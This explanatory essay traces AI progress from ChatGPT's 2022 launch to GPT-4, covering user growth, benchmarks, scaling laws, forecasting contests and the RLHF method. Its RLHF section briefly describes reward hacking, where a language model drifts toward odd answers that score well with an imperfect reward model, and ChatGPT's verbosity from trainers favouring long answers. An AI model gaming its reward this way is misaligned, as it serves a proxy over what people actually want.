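# Did AI speed up between 2022 and 2023, and how much time did that leave to prepare?

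## The events of 2022 and 2023, and what "time to prepare" means

On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in conversation. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model that could also take images as input. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, many researchers, officials and members of the public had come to expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) much sooner than before. Why did AI seem to move so abruptly from an early stage to a fast-moving one, and how did that affect the time regulators and societies had to prepare? These questions are hard to answer because the technology, people's knowledge of it and the speed of institutions can each change without the others, and in those months a change in one was easy to mistake for a change in another.

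### From research preview to 1.2 billion weekly users

OpenAI's staff expected little of ChatGPT. The launch post called it a research preview meant to collect feedback on its strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). Employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced a million users within five days. He later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). So the people who knew the system best underestimated its first-week use by a factor of at least ten, even though they understood what it could do.

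The best-known figure from that winter, 100 million ChatGPT users in January 2023, was an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, not a figure from OpenAI. Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* that the analysts used web traffic data and compared ChatGPT with TikTok, which took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, gave the bank's estimate as 123 million. The number is rough, but either estimate supports the comparison with TikTok.

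Competitors followed quickly. Microsoft announced in February 2023 that it would build the technology into its search engine, Bing. Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude the day OpenAI released GPT-4, and Google opened its own, Bard, a week later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*. Someone who had never used such a program in November could choose among several by the end of March.

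Later counts come from OpenAI and cover weekly users, a stricter measure than the monthly users UBS estimated. 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a Chinese fourth-anniversary retrospective, lists them: 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October. CTV News puts the number at 900 million in late February 2026. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentioned 1.2 billion weekly users, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave the same figure on stage for ChatGPT. The service's percentage growth has slowed recently. Its weekly users doubled in the eight months to October 2025, then took almost a year to grow by another 50%.

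### Language models and benchmarks

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI then trained the model further to give answers that people preferred. Given the words "the capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including a high probability to "Paris". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again, and it can produce whole essays or computer programs this way. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, as GPT-4 was in March 2023.

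Researchers compare models by giving them the same fixed set of test problems, called a benchmark. One common benchmark, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the generation of model behind the first ChatGPT, and 86.4% for GPT-4. This improvement can be correctly described as a gain of about 16 points or as a drop of more than half in the share of wrong answers, from 30.0% to 13.6%, though the two descriptions give rather different impressions of its size.

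The choice of scale matters even more with exams written for people. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 points out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298, an increase from 53% to about 75%. Because most human candidates score between those two marks, the same increase spans roughly the 10th to the 90th percentile. Newspaper readers mostly saw the percentiles. A benchmark can also mislead if its problems were in the training data, since a model may then reproduce answers from its training. OpenAI found portions of BIG-bench, a well-known test, in GPT-4's training data and left that test out of its results.

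### How to read a timeline

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Careful forecasters give the probability that this will have happened by each of several years, rather than naming a single year. The probability can't be lower for a later year than for an earlier one. For example, if a forecaster in 2022 gives a 10% chance by 2030, 15% by 2032 and 50% by 2040, her 10% year is 2030 and her median year is 2040.

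People quote the median year of a forecast but often misread it. If a forecaster's median is 2040, she thinks the event is as likely to happen before then as it is to happen later or never. The median need not be the most likely single year, and a forecaster who doubts that the event will ever happen may have no median year. In a survey, researchers combine many people's forecasts, so "the median" may refer to the middle respondent as well as to the middle of one person's probabilities.

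The 10% year often matters more to someone who has to prepare. People insure their houses against fire even though they think the chance of one is far below 10%. If the event would do serious harm and preparation is slow, a planner who works only from 2040 ignores the cases where it comes early, which leave the least time to prepare.

A timeline also depends on which event it forecasts. A forecast of when a model will pass a bar exam is a timeline, and so is a forecast of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These two events may be decades apart. When two people disagree about timelines, it helps to check first that they mean the same event.

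### Four dates for one technology

The arrival of modern AI, commonly placed at the end of 2022, can refer to several different dates, and these are far apart for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

A capability's laboratory date is when a system with that capability first exists. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT states that the GPT-3.5 models behind it finished training in early 2022. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's document on the newer model's risks, gives August 2022 as the date GPT-4 finished training. So when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, the stronger GPT-4 had already existed for about three months.

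The access date is when outsiders can use the system, and access comes in stages. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, and eventually engaged more than 50. Some members of the public used GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 through the new Bing chat, which had been in preview since February. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that the chat had already been running on GPT-4. Some companies held back comparable systems. Google's laboratory DeepMind had decided against releasing its chatbot Sparrow, also trained with human feedback, for security reasons, and Google's LaMDA was in limited testing, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported when ChatGPT launched.

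Sky TG24's *IA, ChatGPT ha compiuto 4 anni* uses Google searches to date the public's interest in AI to the end of 2022, before which web users showed hardly any. Searches measure curiosity and are weak evidence of what people understood. Only about six in ten American adults were aware of ChatGPT, and 14% had tried it, according to Pew Research Center figures published in May 2023 and included in Search Engine Journal's chronology.

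The date of wide use comes last, and it depends on the threshold chosen, which could be 100 million weekly users or 800 million. It also differs between capabilities of the same product. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations by topic in *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that nearly 80% involved practical guidance, seeking information or writing, while a relatively small share involved computer programming. A count of all users therefore doesn't measure how many rely on any particular capability.

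| | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | Early 2022 | August 2022 |
| Chosen outsiders began testing | – | From August 2022 |
| Public release | 30 November 2022, as ChatGPT | 14 March 2023 |

The public releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 were 104 days apart, but their underlying models finished training about half a year apart (OpenAI's "early 2022" date for GPT-3.5 doesn't allow a more precise figure). Outsiders saw two large advances within fifteen weeks, so part of the impression of speed that winter came from OpenAI's release schedule. A model that has finished training is not yet a product, however. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further from its GPT-3.5 base, and spent the months before March testing GPT-4 and reducing its risks. Still, outsiders could easily overestimate the pace from one model to the next while underestimating how far OpenAI was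 already ahead of anything they had seen.

### Slack

Whether a society has enough time depends on more than the date of the technology. A safeguard also takes time, whether it is a law, a trained inspectorate, a method of testing or a new way of setting exams. The useful quantity is the slack:

slack = (date the safeguard is needed) − (today) − (years the safeguard takes)

A positive result is how long a society could wait before starting work on the safeguard and still finish in time. If the result is negative, the safeguard will be late even if work begins immediately.

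The deadline for a safeguard depends on its purpose. Protection against theft of a model has to be in place by the time the model exists in the laboratory, and rules against misuse by the general public by the time the public gets access. Help for workers whose jobs change can, to some degree, wait until the model is widely used. For GPT-4, the first two deadlines were six or seven months apart, depending on whether one counts the Bing preview as public access. Teachers and editors had to deal with ChatGPT almost as soon as the public could use it. By January 2023, a leading machine learning conference had prohibited papers containing text from such models, except where the text was part of the experiment, according to VentureBeat's review of the year.

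Suppose that the invented forecaster above is forecasting the capability that makes some safeguard necessary, and that the safeguard takes ten years. Work that starts in 2022 then finishes in 2032. That leaves eight years of slack before her median year, 2040, but is two years too late for her 10% year, 2030. Which year a country should plan for depends on how much risk it will accept. She puts the chance that the safeguard will be needed before 2032 at 15%. If news raised that chance to 30% but left her median at 2040, anyone who followed only the median would miss the change.

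Slack can shrink for several reasons, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone. Each row of the table below starts with the eight years people believed they had and ends with three.

| What happens | Slack people believed they had | Slack they really had | Slack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology speeds up, and the need moves from 2040 to 2035 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| The estimate was wrong, and the need was coming in 2035 all along | 8 | 3 | 3 |
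| The safeguard takes 15 years, and people had counted on 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Nobody starts work for five years | 8 | 8 | 3 |

In the second row, only people's knowledge has changed. They never had the five years they seem to have lost, and learning this is useful because they can now plan with the right number. The first row is more worrying than it looks, because a technology that has sped up once may do so again, which puts the remaining three years in doubt. The last two rows concern institutions, and in those cases the technology may be moving exactly as everyone predicted.

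The remedy depends on which of the four cases applies. Slower AI development would give more time to prepare in all of them, but it has drawbacks. If the problem is a slow legislature, shortening the procedure or starting earlier may have fewer drawbacks. If the problem is a wrong estimate, the remedy is to improve forecasting and consider which other estimates share the same fault.

Accounts from the time seldom separate these causes. A Deccan Herald report from the end of 2023 describes European officials who had been caught off guard by AI's evolution, American lawmakers who admitted that they barely understood how it worked, and systems that were advancing too fast for regulators to keep up. The first is a mistaken expectation, the second an institutional weakness, and the third a claim about the technology itself. All three may have been true in 2023, and the report offers no way to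 tell how many years were lost to each.

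## What forecasters expected before ChatGPT, 2020 to November 2022

Most people first noticed language models in the winter of 2022, but a smaller group had been making numerical forecasts of AI progress for years. Their record shows what an informed person could have expected from published work alone, and they underestimated progress. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, scores on two hard benchmarks were far higher than paid forecasters had predicted the previous summer. The arrival date in a much-quoted forecast for general AI had also begun to move earlier around the start of 2022. All this happened even though researchers had known since 2020 that one measure of a language model improves very predictably.

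### Scaling laws

That measure is called the loss. At each point in a test text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. It is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50% and 1.39 for one given 25%, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes and found that the loss falls along a simple curve. If the model has enough text and training time, the curve is

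L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and N₀ is a constant fitted to the data. A relation like this, in which one quantity varies with a fixed power of another, is a power law. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The team found similar curves for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, the total number of calculations in training, with an exponent of 0.050.

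These exponents are small. On the compute curve, using ten times as many calculations lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as many. But some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on spending. With ten times the compute, they recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Many laboratories took this approach, and by 2022 most of the largest models had trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, which means about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They fitted the loss with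 a formula in both quantities:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the network trains on more text.

To test the formula, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

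*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives the formula's fitted constants as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. With these constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's smaller network raises the predicted loss by about 0.03, and its extra training text lowers it by about 0.08. Chinchilla's predicted loss is therefore a little over 2% lower than Gopher's, but its share of wrong answers on MMLU was almost a fifth lower. Someone who knew the drop in loss in advance would have had trouble guessing the drop in wrong answers.

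The constants are less certain than their four decimal places suggest. The replication's estimate of B is about 2,085, with a wide margin of error. The advice to increase a model's size and its training text together has held up better. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked it from the published charts and got the same central estimate, though with a confidence interval more than forty times as wide as the original interval.

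Hoffmann and colleagues say the 2020 advice was different because Kaplan's team used the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. The two teams also counted parameters differently, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). Because the slope of the curve can vary between experimental set-ups, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the power law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. Even so, the 2022 correction let a laboratory get better results for the same money, which a forecaster who extended the 2020 curves would have missed.

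### Why a smooth curve didn't predict abilities

People want to know whether a language model can add, write a program or pass an exam, and the loss curve is a poor guide to any one of those abilities. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, published in February, nine months before ChatGPT. The group worked at Anthropic and included several of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws.

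Their clearest example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely better than guessing, while the largest scored 60%. In a third example, Google models that write short programs improved very little as their number of parameters grew a hundredfold, then their success rate rose from 6% to 13% when the number doubled.

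The paper compares this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the temperature on one day because averaging smooths out daily variation. Sums make up a tiny part of all text, so a model's ability to add can change abruptly with hardly any effect on the average loss. Ganguli and colleagues did not claim to know when or why such jumps happen. One possible reason is that errors compound over a task with many steps. If a task takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%.

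Some abilities also go unnoticed because nobody has asked for them, so a developer may finish training a model without knowing most of what it can do. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, discovered that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

Forecasters could be fairly sure that larger models would come and would be better on average, but they had little idea which tests those models would pass, or when. The predictable average improvement made large investments less risky for companies, and so more attractive.

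### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned AI forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. He later reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. For each date they assigned probabilities across the range of possible scores, so Steinhardt could check both how far the result was from their central guess and whether it fell within the range they considered likely. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes over the four years.

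The four benchmarks were MMLU, MATH and two tests of computer vision. MATH is a collection of about 12,000 problems from school mathematics contests, which the model must answer without a list of options. The best published score on it was 6.9%. Computer science undergraduates tested by its creators scored between 40% and 90%, though they had only an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand.

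| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The contest showed forecasters underestimating language models, but not AI in general. Both language results were above their 90% ranges, and they underestimated progress on MATH by a factor of four. The video result was close to the forecast, and resistance to doctored images improved less than they had expected.

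MMLU scores rose faster than forecasters expected. Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, above the forecast for June 2022. Chinchilla's score in March 2022 was above the 63.4% forecast for June 2023.

Weak forecasters were probably not the only reason the Hypermind forecasts were too low, because a group with a strong record also expected slow progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 score, with no limit on the range it could give. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Hypermind's software did limit the range people could enter, and its prize money came to about $20 a question for each participant (Hoffmann and colleagues counted 73). Steinhardt himself had been surprised in 2021 that the Hypermind crowd expected a score as high as 52% by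 2025. He thinks most machine learning researchers would have guessed lower. He may be right, but hardly any of them had registered a prediction, so this rests on his impression of his colleagues.

Forecasters had not always underestimated progress. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned 111 AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, refers to a July 2021 analysis of 64 questions that had resolved by then. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that the Metaculus crowd had expected more progress than occurred. The results of a 2016 survey of experts were more like those of the contest. Progress in games and robotics fell short of the experts' predictions, while progress in language exceeded them. The experts expected a program that could write simple sorting code in about 2026, and one arrived in 2021.

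### Minerva

Almost all of the gain on MATH came from one paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which presented Minerva, a Google system that raised the record from 6.9% to 50.3%. In *Language models surprised us*, Kelsey Piper and a co-author date the paper's publication to 29 June 2022, the day before the contest's deadline. Steinhardt remembers it coming out on the day of the deadline.

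The team started from PaLM, Google's existing language model, which came in three sizes up to 540 billion parameters. They trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that earlier collections of web text had often stripped out. At test time the model wrote out its working before giving an answer. For the best result, it attempted each problem 64 times and the team took the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct answers tend to agree, because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right.

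| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| Minerva, 8 billion parameters, one attempt | 14.1% |
| davinci-002, OpenAI's latest public model | 19.1% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, one attempt | 33.6% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

Extra mathematical training added about 25 points to the largest model's score, and choosing its most common answer added another 17. Size mattered much less. The smallest Minerva outscored a PaLM more than sixty times as large without the extra training. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned that larger models alone would bring slow progress on MATH and that better methods would be needed. The warning was correct, and the methods arrived within a year and a half.

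The table also shows how poor a starting point the forecasters had. When the Minerva team ran OpenAI's public model on the full test, it scored almost three times the published record. The ability already existed in a product that anyone could pay to use, but no paper had reported the number. (The scoring counts a correct final answer whatever the quality of the working, so all of these figures somewhat overstate the quality of the reasoning.)

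If Google had published two days later, the official result for June 2022 would have been 6.9%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. A single deadline is a crude test when progress comes in large jumps. But Google's result would still have surprised the forecasters in the next round, since they expected 21% in June 2023, 31% in June 2024, and no score above 50% until 2025.

### Better forecasts for 2023

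Steinhardt responded by forecasting the next round himself. In July 2022 he spent an hour on it with his research group and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. For MATH, they listed possible improvements to Minerva and guessed how many points each might add. They also drew a straight line through the two known results, which gave 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first large jump, so they assumed 60% of the earlier pace and got 71%. Steinhardt then raised the forecast a little, partly because he had underestimated progress before and partly because the Metaculus crowd's forecast was higher.

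For MMLU, he noticed that Chinchilla and Minerva had different strengths. On the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A system with the strengths of both would therefore score about 74%, even without any new inventions.

| June 2023 | Hypermind median | Steinhardt's median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
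| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, which is about as good as one can hope for. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. They could have read Steinhardt's post saying their MMLU number was too low before their forecasts closed.

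Two correct forecasts are limited evidence, and Steinhardt graded them himself. He also published his reasons, so we can check those too. He expected MMLU scores to rise mainly through general scaling, and they did, since GPT-4 held the record. On MATH, he got most of the sources of improvement right but forgot that newer models would train on more text as well as being larger.

The Hypermind forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI was therefore close to settling the MMLU question while outsiders were still guessing at the answer. One forecaster in this round later wrote that he had skipped the question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some of the apparent foresight or blindness in 2022 came from differences in access to unreleased results.

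### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most elaborate forecasting effort of the period was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months of 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI or other large-scale risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Some questions extended to 2100, too late to award prizes based on the outcomes, so the institute rewarded long-range answers by how well participants predicted the forecasts of other skilled people. All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, thirty days before ChatGPT's release.

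*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar with the institute, reports the AI results. For one question, forecasters estimated when a system would be able to do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a particular Atari game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, and their 90% range began in 2029. Only nine AI specialists answered, and their median was also 2046.

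Participants who expected advanced AI sooner cited recent progress and the possibility that scaling laws would continue to hold. Those who expected it later thought it would require new breakthroughs or that training text would run out, and pointed to the poor record of earlier predictions about AI. Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together, but the AI specialists ended further apart than they started.

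The long-range answers depended heavily on the wording. Superforecasters gave a chance of about 21% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. When a survey after the tournament asked them directly about AI that could fully substitute for human labour, they gave it a 13% chance by 2070, a lower figure for a date twenty years later. Bostrom might apply a looser standard, but in the same survey 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072, while only 26% had put the chance by 2070 at 50% or higher. Superforecasters had excellent records on questions about elections and wars over the next year or so, but it isn't clear that their skill carries over to questions about the second half of the century.

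Their shorter-range forecasts, for MATH and MMLU scores in 2024, are easier to check. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% by 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning. In August 2023 Steinhardt compared the final forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd, which had another year of information. A result above the superforecasters' 95th percentile should have had about a 5% chance, but the Metaculus crowd gave it 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. The AI specialists did better, with 15% and 30% chances of a result above their own 95th percentile. This comparison is provisional because it uses later forecasts, not actual results, but it suggests that the superforecasters had updated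 too little even after Minerva.

Participants also misjudged what companies would spend. The experts and the superforecasters both thought that the most expensive training run by 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. Piper and her co-author were baffled by that number and expected a run above $1 billion by 2025. The experts had started with much higher estimates but lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, and this persuasion seems to have removed useful information from their forecast.

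### The fall in Metaculus's dates

Metaculus, which lets anyone post a forecast and combines the answers into one, has two well-known questions on general AI. The easier one, "weak AGI", requires a single system to pass a set of demanding tests, and the harder one adds requirements, including more of the physical tasks people can do. The predicted date for the harder question drifted later for most of 2021, then began moving sharply earlier before ChatGPT was released.

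Participants in a 2023 online discussion, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, disagreed about exactly when the crowd's predictions turned. They plotted the predictions against the date they were made. One participant saw an upside-down V with its peak around December 2021, and found this puzzling because the obvious explanations, Chinchilla, PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2, all came out later. Another saw a single steep revision in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat line. A third thought the data were too noisy to pick out a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than some from late 2021. He suggested that people might have been reacting to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, because it was attracting attention around then.

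The slope is no more certain than the turning point. A straight line fitted to all the data shows the predicted date moving 5.5 years closer for every year that passed. A line fitted only to the data from 2022 onward gives a rate of 16 years per year and implies AGI by October 31, 2023. That date passed without AGI, which is a good reason not to extrapolate forecasts as if they were measurements.

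Whichever reading is right, ChatGPT can't have started the fall. If the fall began in early 2022, people may have been responding to research papers. That explanation fits a December 2021 start less well, although Gopher came out that month. The combined date could also have moved without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers to the public forecasting site expected AI sooner than the regulars did.

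### Cotra's revision

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published one of the most influential forecasts of the period. It concerned transformative AI, meaning software that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model, known as biological anchors, used comparisons with the brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median year was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

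Cotra shortened her timeline by ten years, which is a large change in two years. She listed several changes to her assumptions, all of which shortened the timeline, and attributed them mostly to further thought and conversations with other people. Events in the world, which would include the release of Chinchilla, PaLM and Minerva, played a smaller part. If her account is right, the revision is better evidence of weaknesses in the 2020 estimate than of the speed of AI progress between 2020 and 2022.

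One of those weaknesses, the model's figure for algorithmic progress, has become clearer since. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which researchers learn to get the same result from less compute. Only one study of that rate was available to her in 2020, and its figure now looks much too low. Yet raising it was not among her main changes in 2022. Sceptics have wondered whether she was partly following the opinion of people around her, which was moving the same way. They have no direct evidence, and it would be very hard to prove or rule out.

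Here is where the main forecasts stood on 31 October 2022:

| Forecaster | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weak AGI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | AGI, harder definition | 2040 |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Tournament experts | System that passes the four tests | 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters | System that passes the four tests | 2060 |

The forecasts were about different events, but that explains only part of the spread. As Hadshar notes, the tournament's four tests are harder than Metaculus's weak definition and easier than its other definition. Someone who agreed with Metaculus on both would expect a system to pass the four tests between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters' median was 2060, twenty years after the end of that range. A government that asked for expert advice in the month before ChatGPT could have received either answer, each based on a respectable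 method.

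## What was new in ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new in different ways, so they need separate treatment. ChatGPT was a model from an existing generation that OpenAI had trained further to hold a conversation, and developers had been able to pay for similar models for months. GPT-4 was a stronger underlying model, which only OpenAI and its chosen testers had used before early 2023.

### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

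In its launch post, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of an earlier model, InstructGPT, trained using the same methods with slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al.) had described those methods in March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT's release.

OpenAI began with GPT-3, its language model from 2020. GPT-3 had already gone through pretraining, the long first stage of learning to predict the next token. A pretrained model continues text plausibly, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. If someone types "How do I get wine out of a carpet?", a plausible continuation is another question about carpets, because many web pages are lists of questions. OpenAI changed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. Researchers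 had developed the technique on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to text.

First, about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI chose with a screening test, wrote good answers to prompts (the text a user types in). Most prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, and the contractors wrote the rest. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers to about 13,000 prompts. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the resulting model already followed instructions much better than the original GPT-3.

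Ranking answers is quicker than writing them, so the contractors next ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Every ranking contains many pairs, and nine answers make 36. The researchers used the pairs to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

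Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the number the reward model gives an answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a person would prefer y_w. If both answers get the same number, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer's number is higher by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the preferred answer's number relative to the other's.

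The reward model predicted about 70% of the choices of people whose rankings it had not been trained on, which is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another, about 73%.

In the last stage, the supervised model answered about 31,000 further prompts without any human marking. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The risk in this stage is that the reward model is only an approximation. With enough training, a language model can end up producing odd answers that get a high score and that no person would like. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

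objective = r(x, y) − β log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p_old is the probability that the supervised model gave to it, and β sets how heavily drift counts. An answer that has become twice as likely costs 0.69β, and one that has become a thousand times as likely costs 6.9β. The model can move a long way from its starting point only where the reward rises enough to pay for it. The final versions also included some ordinary next-token training, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation.

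To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue, and then ran several rounds of ranking and reinforcement learning. In its launch post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against. It also said that ChatGPT was wordy, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

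### What human feedback changed

For the InstructGPT paper, contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, a model more than a hundred times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

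Some of that gap came from how people prompted GPT-3. When the researchers put a few well-chosen examples before each request to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71%. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had about the same preferences as the first. So the result doesn't depend on using judges whose preferences the model was trained to match, although both groups came from the same suppliers.

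Feedback mostly made existing abilities easier to use, and did not make the small model more knowledgeable than the large one. GPT-3 could already perform many of the same tasks, such as answering questions about computer code, but it needed careful prompting. Feedback also made the model invent information less often on tasks where it should have used only the text supplied. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

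Benchmark scores reflected little of this, and some fell. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was because public benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 were predicting scores on MMLU and MATH. Even if they had predicted both perfectly, they would have known little about how useful a tuned model would be to an ordinary person.

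### From the laboratory to the public

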